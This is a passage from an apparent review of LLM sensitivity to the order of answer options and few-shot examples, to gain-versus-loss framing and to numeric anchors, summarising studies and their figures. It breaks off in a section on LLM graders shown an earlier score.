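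As with format sensitivity, part of the measured order effect comes from how answers are scored. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's most probable letter with the answer it wrote. For Gemma-7B, the two disagreed on 56.8% of MMLU questions. The researchers also shuffled the options and measured inconsistency by entropy, which is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if it is split evenly between two options. Gemma-7B averaged 0.87 by letter probabilities and 0.56 by written answers. For Mistral-7B, whose letters and written answers disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, the average was 0.52 by either method. Scoring the written answers therefore reduced the measured order effect in some models but did not remove it.

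### The swap test

The simplest way to measure a position preference is to ask the same question many times in each order. Suppose a model chooses option X over option Y in 90% of runs when X comes first and in 60% when X comes second. Averaged over both orders, its preference for X is 75%, and position shifts this by 15 points either way. The model favors X in both orders, but a tester who used only one order would overstate or understate the preference.

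The shift of 15 points applies only to this pair. Zheng and colleagues assume that a model's probability for an option is proportional to a weight for its label and place, multiplied by a weight for its content. In the example, the odds for X are 9 to 1 when it comes first and 1.5 to 1 when it comes second. If q is the odds from content alone and r is the factor by which coming first multiplies them, then

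q × r = 9 and q / r = 1.5, so q = √13.5 ≈ 3.67 and r = √6 ≈ 2.45

With the same factor of 2.45, a model with no preference between two options on content will choose whichever comes first 71% of the time, a shift of 21 points from an even split. If it would choose one option 99% of the time on content alone, it will choose that option 99.6% of the time when it comes first and 97.6% when it comes second, a shift of about one point. A constant preference for the first position can therefore decide close calls but barely affect clear ones, which is the pattern Pezeshkpour and Hruschka described.

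On this assumption, the preference for X based on content alone is 78.6% (odds of 3.67 to 1). This is slightly more than the simple average of 75%, which is how often the model would choose X if the order were random.

### What averaging over orders repairs

With more than two options, testers usually average over rotations of the list. For four options, this takes four prompts, compared with 24 for every possible order. Averaging prevents an option from gaining an advantage because of its position. It can also improve accuracy. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka took the majority vote over 10 random orders, InstructGPT gained between 1.0 and 8.0 points and GPT-4 between 0 and 2.0.

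A method that needs less computation, which Zheng and colleagues call PriDe, estimates a model's preference for each letter from about 5% of the questions, asked in several orders, then divides that preference out of the probabilities for the remaining questions. Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with combining each order and its reverse. Both methods roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the letter of the correct answer, but combining two orders removed about a third of the flips, while PriDe removed almost none. PriDe corrected the overall lean toward certain letters but left most of the individual answers unstable.

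Averaging over option orders can make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate, because on some questions the model settles on the same wrong option. An average can also hide why a model chose an option, because if X and Y each come first in half of the runs, a model that always picks the first option will choose X half the time, as will a model that is indifferent between them. Reporting the results for each order separately distinguishes the two.

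People who use a model normally see its answer for only one order of the options. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using a single order changed the measured rate of "unknown" answers on a social-bias test by only 0.21 points. But for 7.8% of the questions, whether the model answered or abstained depended on the order of the options.

Rearranging the options also doesn't remove clues in their content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options from 400 legal questions without the questions, and placed the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. The models' average scores were within 2.2 points of their scores in the original order, so position preferences did not explain how they recognized correct answers.

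### The order of few-shot examples

Few-shot examples, like answer options, have to be put in some order. *ABCD* (2026) lists the examples as a separate source of bias in multiple-choice tests, alongside the labels, the order of the options and the method of extracting the answer. The main early findings come from two 2021 papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had no instruction training.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, asked GPT-3 to label movie reviews as positive or negative after showing it four labeled examples. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version, rearranging the examples could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In one prompt with only two examples, putting the positive review first instead of second lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

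They identified three tendencies behind these changes:

- Majority label bias: the model favored the label that appeared most often in the examples.
- Recency bias: it favored labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and one final negative one, it labeled nearly 90% of reviews negative.
- Common token bias: it favored words that were frequent in its training data. When sorting texts into 14 balanced categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

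These tendencies often shifted the probabilities of all the answers in the same direction. In one case, the model gave most reviews a high probability of being positive. Counting a review as positive only if that probability was above 68%, instead of 50%, would have made the model 94% accurate. The model could distinguish the reviews well, but the examples had moved the point at which it switched from one label to the other.

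Zhao and colleagues measured the shift by keeping the examples the same and replacing the review with a neutral input such as "N/A". In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. To correct the shift, their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the neutral input. If GPT-3 gives a review a 60% probability of being positive, the adjusted scores are 0.97 for positive (0.60 / 0.618) and 1.05 for negative (0.40 / 0.382), so the answer becomes negative. With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%.

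Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. With four examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter model improved from 59.1% to 79.9% on movie reviews, while the 175-billion-parameter model, already at 93.6%, improved to 94.3%. The gain also depended on the neutral input. In a test with one example, using "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while using "the man." raised it from 66.5% to 79.4%.

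Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples and found no order that worked well in general. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% on the next largest. The correlation between how two sizes of GPT-3 ranked the orders was only 0.05. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. The largest GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation across orders of 0.6 points on movie reviews, but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

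In most of the bad orders, the model gave far too many inputs the same label, which fits the shift that Zhao and colleagues described. When Lu and colleagues applied calibration, accuracy rose but still varied widely between orders, so a general shift toward one label explains only part of the effect.

### Reordering examples compared with replacing them

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of changing the examples in a prompt with the effect of reordering them. They used 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. For each task, they drew 10 sets of 8 to 28 examples and arranged each set in 10 orders, giving 100 prompts. They tested every prompt on the same 500 questions.

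To apply the same order to different sets, they sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and rearranged every sorted list in the same way. They measured the effect of order as the standard deviation of accuracy across the 10 orders of a set, averaged over the sets. They measured the effect of selection as the standard deviation of accuracy across the 10 sets in a given order, averaged over the orders. The table gives both in percentage points, averaged over the models.

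| Dataset | Task | Effect of order | Effect of selection | Selection / order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topics | 2.73 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| NYT Topics | News topics | 2.29 | 2.23 | 0.97 |
| NYT Locations | Places in the news | 1.89 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| DBPedia | Encyclopedia categories | 2.68 | 3.08 | 1.15 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.58 |
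| MATH | Harder mathematics | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.33 |

The effect of order averaged 1.97 points and the effect of selection 2.25, only about 14% more. Selection mattered relatively more on the mathematics problems, where models write out a solution, than on the tasks with a fixed set of answers. Larger models tended to vary less under both kinds of change, with some exceptions. The ratio of the selection effect to the order effect ranged from 1.67 for Gemma-3 27B to 0.85 for GPT-5-nano, which was more sensitive to order than to selection.

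A ratio near 1 does not prove that order and selection have equally large effects of their own, because some variation counts toward both. Suppose set 1 scores 84% in order A and 80% in order B, while set 2 scores 80% in A and 84% in B. Both sets and both orders average 82%, but the scores vary as much across orders as across sets because each set works best in a different order.

Other results suggest that the best order of examples depends on the dataset. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on up to 1,000 labeled practice questions and kept the best. On classification tasks, this order was 99% as accurate as the best order for the test questions. But the best order for GSM8K was only about as accurate as a random order on MATH, and vice versa.

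Averages can also hide how much depends on individual examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, added 20 examples one at a time, in many orders, to prompts for eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose over about the first eight examples and then leveled off, but accuracy under individual orders kept fluctuating erratically up to 20. A single example could raise or lower accuracy compared with no examples, depending on the example.

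### Whether examples teach the task

Few-shot examples could teach a model how to do a task, or they could mainly show it which task to do and how to present the answer. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so a negative review might be labeled "positive". They used 16 examples per prompt and six models, including GPT-3, each with two ways of scoring the answers.

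Giving the examples random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks, and the models still did much better than with no examples. Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted a label from the text, but by at most 2 when it predicted the text from each possible label. When the examples contained only texts or only labels, the models did about as poorly as with no examples, or worse.

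Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly show the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. A model can already connect praise with the word "positive" from its initial training, so it doesn't need correct examples to teach it that. They argued that the models did not learn the task from the prompt in the strict sense of learning a new link between inputs and labels, but did learn it in a broader sense, because the examples helped them adapt to the task and answer more accurately.

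Random labels are a fairly weak test, however, because about half of them will be correct when there are only two labels. Making every label wrong is a stronger test. In that test, GPT-J, an open model from 2021, kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification. Min and colleagues also cite later work by Kim and others, who found that reversed labels substantially lowered classification performance. These losses show that the models made some use of the link between texts and labels.

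Examples matter more when the model cannot already know the rule. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the values of mathematical functions. Each prompt used functions with newly drawn coefficients, so the network had to infer the current function from the examples to predict accurately. Predictions for a quadratic function got worse when examples of a linear function came before the quadratic ones, but gradually improved with more quadratic examples. These networks were trained only on such problems, so the experiment shows that a transformer can learn a rule from examples, but not how often large language models do so in ordinary prompts.

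Order effects show that models do not treat examples purely as evidence for a rule, because independent examples support the same rule in any order. But a model can be sensitive to their order and still learn something from them. To find out whether it does, researchers need to change the rule the examples follow and check whether the answers change to match.

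## Do models choose differently when the same outcomes are called gains or losses?

Many models choose differently when the same outcomes are called gains or losses. In a November 2026 experiment, six models released in 2024 and 2025 chose between a safe option and a gamble without reasoning first. All six picked the safe option more often when the prompt presented the outcomes as gains than when it presented them as losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points. When people ask for advice about a risky action, gain or loss wording often changes how certain a model's answer is, but rarely changes a yes to a no.

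### The disease problem

The standard test comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs:

- The first program saves 200 people for certain.
- The second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one.

On average, the second program also saves 200 people (600 × 1/3). Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain program. Another group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the certain program, 400 people die. Under the other, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. In this group, 22% chose the certain program, a framing gap of 50 points. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, described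 such reversals as violations of invariance, the principle that a rational preference should not depend on how the options are described.

Their explanation, prospect theory, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A simple version gives an outcome x the value

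v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses

where a is below 1 and λ, the measure of loss aversion, is above 1. Suppose that a is 0.5, which makes the arithmetic easy. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3 ≈ 8.2, so the certain program wins. In terms of deaths, losing 400 people for certain is worth −20λ and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3λ, so the gamble wins. Kahneman and Tversky add that people overweight certain outcomes, which pushes in the same direction in both versions.

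The size of λ does not affect this reversal, because λ multiplies the values of both options in the loss version. Loss aversion appears to be weak in language models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated λ at between 0.88 and 1.59 in the models it tested, compared with about 2.25 in a standard estimate for people. A λ of 1 means that losses and gains count equally. These models could still reverse their choices in the disease problem if their values for gains and losses curve as the theory describes. Some form of prospect theory best fit the choices of eight of the nine models, although a good fit does not show that a model computes anything like the theory's values.

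### Six models with and without extra information

Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four problems with the same structure, in which a disease outbreak threatens 600 people, a reserve fund of $600,000 is at risk, a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment, and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. In each, the safe option saves one third for certain, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. In two of the problems, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success. In the other two, the chance is given as a range of 10% to 50%, so neither option is clearly better.

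In the original set, the outbreak and fund problems were worded as gains and the storm and wildfire problems as losses, so a difference in choices between the two wordings could have come from the topics. The researchers therefore added a version of each problem with the opposite wording, and their main comparison gives every topic equal weight under both wordings.

They also tested whether models depend less on wording when they know more about the options. In three conditions, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, which covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. The model saw only the titles at first, then named the cards it wanted, read them and answered A or B. A fourth condition had no cards. The six models made 11,519 choices across the original problems and two paraphrases of each. The table gives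 the framing gaps in the main comparison, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

GPT-4.1's gap almost disappeared because with four cards it chose the safe option under loss wording too, in 96% of runs compared with 38% without cards. GPT-4o-mini also chose the safe option more often with four cards, but the increase was larger under gain wording (from 83% to 100%) than under loss wording (from 23% to 34%), so its gap grew. Chandramouli and Gernand counted a gap as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3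 with two met this standard.

It is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from the information itself. Models answered in a single turn when they had no cards but had to choose cards first when they were available, so the change in prompt format may explain part of the drop between zero and two cards. Raising the limit from two cards to four kept the same format, and the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

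The cards also favored the safe option. In the outbreak problem, for example, the gamble would need about two weeks to take effect and could have unknown side effects, according to the cards. With three or four cards, nearly every run included the worst-case card, and most models also tended to choose the reliability card, which repeated that the gamble was uncertain. Without cards, four of the six models already chose the safe option in at least 97% of runs under gain wording, so a new reason to choose it could barely raise that share except under loss wording. The gap between the two wordings would then shrink even if these models were as sensitive to wording as before. A third possibility is that the cards helped by showing both wordings, since the benefits card described what would be saved and the worst-case card what would be lost. Balancing the cards between the two options would help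 separate these explanations.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak problem when it was worded as 400 deaths. On that version, they chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs with cards, compared with at least 96% on every other problem. Without the outbreak problem, the gaps with cards were at most 3 points. This problem closely resembles the published disease problem, which the models may have encountered in training, and it is the only one that mentions deaths. The two wordings may also not be equivalent, because "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and readers may make their own assumptions about them.

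Without cards, paraphrasing a problem while keeping its gain or loss wording also moved a model's gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A gap measured with one set of sentences therefore only roughly predicts how the model will respond to another. These results apply only to models that answer directly, since *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording.

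Chandramouli and Gernand gave the original four problems to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When students opened no more than one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points when calculated before rounding. The gap was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference of more than 10 points.

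These figures do not show that reading more protects people from framing. The students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have differed in interest or care. They also saw no mirrored problems and always answered the two gain problems first, so the topic, tiredness or problem order could have produced some of the 19-point gap. For the same reasons, that gap cannot be compared directly with the models' gaps.

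### Advice about a risky action

People seeking a model's advice are more likely to ask whether they should do something than to ask it to choose between a sure thing and a gamble. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of request with 240 scenarios about health, money, legal disputes, and education or careers. In one, a person with $20,000 in savings is considering putting $8,000 into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario appeared with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. The models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain", and rate its risk from 1 to 5.

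Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of comparisons. The share was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. To check how much of this was chance, the researchers put conversational versions of 32 scenarios to three of the models and ran each prompt three times. Two answers to the same prompt differed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed 34.3% of the time.

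Of the 2,153 changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain". The model switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63% of comparisons. In 1,301 of the changes, the model was uncertain under gain wording and advised against the action under loss wording. In another 681, it recommended the action under gain wording and became uncertain under loss wording. These two groups make up 92% of the changes, and in both, the loss wording led to less favorable advice.

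The models also rated the action as riskier under loss wording, by an average of 0.29 points. Three people rated a sample of the responses without knowing which wording had produced them, and scored the risk as presented to the user at 3.51 under loss wording and 3.24 under gain wording. The way a user states the odds can therefore make the answer more discouraging even if it doesn't change a yes to a no.

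Prospect theory's account of the disease problem explains why someone would prefer a gamble to a certain loss, so it does not apply directly to these scenarios, which contain no certain option. A simpler possibility is that mentioning failure leads the model to give more prominence to an action's disadvantages, but the experiment did not test why the advice changed. It also could not show which version produced better advice. Most scenarios leave out what the person wants and how much loss they could tolerate, so "uncertain" may often be a sensible answer.

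### Restating probabilities as a remedy

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of making the advice more consistent, using the same 32 scenarios and three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The first replaced the gain or loss sentence with a standard one that gave both probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the action would lead to a positive outcome and a 40% chance that it would not. This reduced the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. The second kept the original sentence but told the model to work out both probabilities and disregard the positive or negative phrasing. This reduced the share only to 22.8%.

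The standard sentence succeeds almost automatically because it replaces both the gain and loss versions, so the model receives the same prompt twice. The remaining 6.7% is about what one would expect from asking an unchanged question again. The instruction, by contrast, leaves the difference in wording in place and tests whether a model can disregard it. The three models could do so only in part.

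Restating the odds can still be useful because software could do it automatically before passing a request to a model. This is easiest when there are only two outcomes and the user has given the probability of one. The standard sentence has to mention one outcome first, and the order might affect the model's advice. Zhang and colleagues always put the favorable outcome first and report no test of the reverse order.

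### Same facts, different emphasis

In the disease problem, a reader can subtract the number saved from the total to get the number of deaths. Other experiments use descriptions that are harder to derive from each other. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked models to imagine a vote in which every living person chooses A or B. In one version, models read that anyone who chooses A will survive, and that those who choose B will die if fewer than half of people choose B. In the other, they read that those who choose B will die if a majority chooses A, and that everyone will survive if a majority chooses B.

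Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 runs under the first wording and 39 of 40 under the second. Grok models chose it in 14 and 21 of 40, respectively. Wang and Zhang treat the wordings as logically equivalent, but the second doesn't say that A is always safe or what happens if the vote is tied, and it gives more prominence to the outcome in which everyone lives. The result shows that changing which consequences a prompt spells out can greatly shift models' choices, though each model answered only five times per wording.

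Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, studied emphasis on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 decisions between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They used language models to rewrite each decision in three ways:

- Value-tinted narration retells the scenario so that it highlights a value such as security or independence.
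- Temporal framing stresses the short-term effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other.
- Vivid narration describes one option as an action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

Each rewrite favored the option the model had not originally chosen. The main tests used three small open models. Each model answered every prompt 10 times, and the majority answer counted as its decision.

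The paper reports an average flip rate of 28.6%, but its detailed results give that figure for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 21.9% for Mistral-7B and 32.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the average of the three is 27.6%. Plain paraphrases, with no intended change of emphasis, also changed many decisions. Averaged over the three models, the flip rate was 41% for value-tinted narration, compared with 20% for paraphrases of the same kind of text, and 30% for temporal framing, also compared with 20%. Vivid narration had a rate of 13%, slightly below the 15% for paraphrases, so there is no sign that vividness had an effect of its own.

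The conference abstract for *FRAGILE* adds that the flips consistently followed the direction the frame was meant to push. But in the full paper's design, any flip would count as following the frame, even one caused by chance, because there were only two options and the frame always favored the one the model had not chosen. The comparison with paraphrases is better evidence.

FRAGILE is meant to preserve the facts of each decision, but its versions are not logically equivalent in the way that 200 saved and 400 dead out of 600 are. A post described as "a contested idea raising an open debate" is not necessarily "unsafe for people". In one published example of temporal framing, a plan to fund a community's immediate needs becomes a plan to fund its "enduring needs", which is arguably a different plan. Timing can be a good reason for a choice, especially in triage, where temporal framing changed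 79% of Llama's decisions. FRAGILE is therefore a broader test than the disease problem, because it measures how much a model's decision depends on emphasis, connotation and suggested urgency. Some of that dependence may be reasonable.

### What the internal representations show

Hwang and colleagues also looked for traces of the frames inside the three models. They used the logit lens, which takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and scores possible next tokens as the model normally would after its last layer. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the state represents. Under temporal framing, these tokens included "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral. Under value-tinted narration, which changed the most decisions, the tokens were mostly word fragments with no clear meaning. Cases where the decision flipped began to differ clearly from the others only in the later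 layers.

A model that has just read about immediate effects may represent them whether or not they influence its choice, so finding "immediate" in a hidden state does not show that urgency caused the decision. Changing the hidden states provides stronger evidence. The researchers identified four directions in which temporal and vivid framing tended to move the states, and removed those components while the model processed the prompt. They also instructed the model to rely on core values and shifted the hidden state toward the model's description of its own values. For Llama under temporal framing, the full method reduced the flip rate from 30.2% to 13.3%. When they kept the other two changes but did not remove the four directions, the rate was 45.6%. This suggests that the directions carry part of the frame's influence, at least when the other two changes are in place.

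Greater consistency sometimes made the decisions worse. On role conflicts with value-laden narration, the method lowered Mistral's accuracy by 18.8 points, to 42.1%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that steering a model toward its own values may conflict with judging which obligation matters most.

### When the setting changes the direction of the effect

Loss wording does not always make models take more risks. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) gave five model configurations a choice between a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, all worth 0.5 points on average. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. The scenarios ranged from a business merger to a border dispute.

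In the border dispute, the models chose the safe option in 68% of runs under the gain version and 25% under the loss version. In a story about changing careers, the pattern reversed, with 42% choosing the safe option under the gain version and 87% under the loss version. The wording made almost no difference in the merger scenario. Payne concludes that the models have learned different attitudes to risk for different subjects, which would explain why a general rule about gains and losses predicts only some of the results.

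The largest gap, 81 points, came from a story about a championship game, but the two versions of the story also differed in their facts. In the gain version the game is tied, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach losing that badly has a reason to gamble, and GPT-4o cited the deficit and the time remaining when it explained its choice. This result therefore reflects the different situation as much as the wording.

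Payne also removed the stories and presented the choice to GPT-4o and o3 in mathematical notation. Both models were indifferent between the options every time, whether the numbers represented gains or losses. Payne takes this as evidence that the bias lies in the language of the scenarios. But in the solution Payne prints, o3 uses a value function that counts every point equally, which makes the three options equal. If the problem specified that function, the models only had to do the arithmetic and didn't have to decide how to weigh gains, losses and risk.

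## How do irrelevant numbers pull a model's estimates?

Anchoring occurs when an estimate shifts toward a number mentioned beforehand, even an uninformative one. A small language model's estimates can follow a random number almost completely, while those of some larger models from 2026 hardly change. Numbers that could pass for evidence, such as a seller's opening price or an earlier grade, shift larger models' estimates too. Researchers have traced part of the effect to particular connections inside a few open models, but this does not establish whether a model treats the number as a reason.

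### The two-step test

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Many later experiments also ask for a comparison with a given number, called the anchor, and then for an estimate.

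The anchoring index expresses the effect as a share of the distance between the anchors:

index = (mean estimate after the high anchor − mean estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 200 and 1,000 and the mean estimates are 400 and 640, the index is 240 / 800 = 0.30. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Tversky and Kahneman's medians give 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36. The index doesn't show which anchor shifted the estimates. If people who saw no anchor also estimated 400, the high anchor produced the whole effect.

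In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models two kinds of test. The first used 60 questions in the two-step form. For example, they asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. In the second, which had no comparison step, they put an unrelated statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before each of 40 questions and compared the answers with those given without it. Most models answered each version 100 times.

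In the two-step test, a question counted as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. Huang and colleagues cite 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range in people. In the other test, the difference had to be significant and the answers had to change by more than 20% on average. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Average index, two-step test | Questions anchored, two-step test | Questions anchored, unrelated number |
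|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Both measures can overstate anchoring. Huang and colleagues calculated the index from medians and took its absolute value, so an estimate that moved away from the anchors raised the average as much as one that moved toward them. The 20% criterion also counts changes in either direction, and random variation between runs adds to the count.

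The two-step anchors also carried some information about the answer, because they lay between half and twice the true value. One question asked how much water the world's avocado farms use each year. The answer is 6.9 billion cubic meters, and the anchors were 3.65 and 10.85 billion. A model with no information about the answer would usually improve its guess by moving toward either number. The unrelated numbers had less effect, perhaps because models give less weight to numbers with no connection to the question. But the test with unrelated numbers also left out the comparison step and used a different measure, so comparing the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of relevance.

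### The same number from a random or a reliable source

A more direct test keeps the number the same and changes its stated source. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 50 factual questions with anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Another attributed it to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so it measures ratios instead of differences.

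For random numbers, the index was about 0.95 in Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so the model's estimates differed by a factor of about 2.15, almost as much as if it had copied the anchors. The index was 0.04 in gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, and also small in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The result for GPT-6.1 Sol is weak evidence of resistance to anchoring, because a preliminary check suggested that it could already answer the questions correctly. Jhang points out that a model that can do so can reasonably ignore even a reliable source that contradicts the correct answer.

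The index also changed when Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, falling to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rising to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b.

Random numbers can also affect judgments that have no single correct answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a shoplifting case preceded by the sum of two dice. Changing the sum changed the average sentence Jev gave. An earlier experiment had found that random numbers also changed the average sentence given by experienced legal professionals. Jev answered nine trick questions correctly in all 4,500 runs, so it was not generally prone to careless errors.

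### Confidence and reliance on advice

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, describe an earlier finding by Owusu and Feldman (2026) that a model's resistance to anchors depends on its confidence as well as on whether it knows the answer. An anchor could sway an accurate model with low confidence, and a model that was confident in a wrong answer could still resist.

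This resembles the way a sensible person uses advice. Suppose someone has an estimate of their own and hears another from an independent source. If the errors in both are normally distributed, the best combination is

estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × own estimate, with w = s² / (s² + t²)

where s is the standard deviation of the errors in the person's own estimate and t is the same for the source. If both are 200, the advice gets half the weight. If the person's own figure is much more reliable, with s = 50, the advice gets only 6%. For someone who follows this rule, the anchoring index equals w. The earlier example, with its index of 0.30, is what would result from an own estimate of about 486 and a weight of 30% on the anchor.

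The link between a model's confidence and its resistance to an anchor cannot show whether the model weighs the anchor as advice. An anchor that always raised the score of the matching answer by the same amount would also affect close calls more than clear ones, just as a constant preference for the first option does.

The two accounts differ when the number is known to come from a random source. Such a number carries no information about the answer, so t is in effect infinite and the weight should be zero, however unsure the listener is. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 does not fit the advice account, because the prompt stated that the number was random. The small indices in other models are compatible with that account, but they could also come from high confidence.

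### Opening prices

In a negotiation, a high opening price can serve as an anchor. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one model sell a product to another copy of the same model. They used 161 products and ran 322 negotiations in each of three conditions:

- The seller received no instruction about tactics.
- The prompt told the seller to open above its target price.
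- The seller had the same instruction, and the buyer's prompt revealed it.

Their utility scores can be converted to a scale on which 0% is the buyer's target price and 100% is the seller's. Instructing the seller to open high raised the average price from 73% to 99% for GPT-4o, from 56% to 94% for GPT-4, from 41% to 85% for Llama 3 70B and from 69% to 97% for Qwen2.5-32B. When the buyer was warned, average prices fell only partway back, to between 71% and 94%. When QwQ, a reasoning model, was the buyer and was warned, it did as well on average as it did against a seller who didn't use the tactic.

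These results show that the tactic works on models, but an opening price is relevant because it gives the buyer some indication of what the seller might accept. A buyer who raises an offer in response may be reasoning sensibly. The instruction may also have made sellers tougher throughout the negotiation. In one published example about an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150 without the instruction, and opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450 with it. The final price was $300 higher although the opening price was only $200 higher, so the buyer's reaction to the opening price is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

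### Judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use one model to grade another's work, and the grader's prompt may include a score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. In one condition, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was actually a random number below 4.

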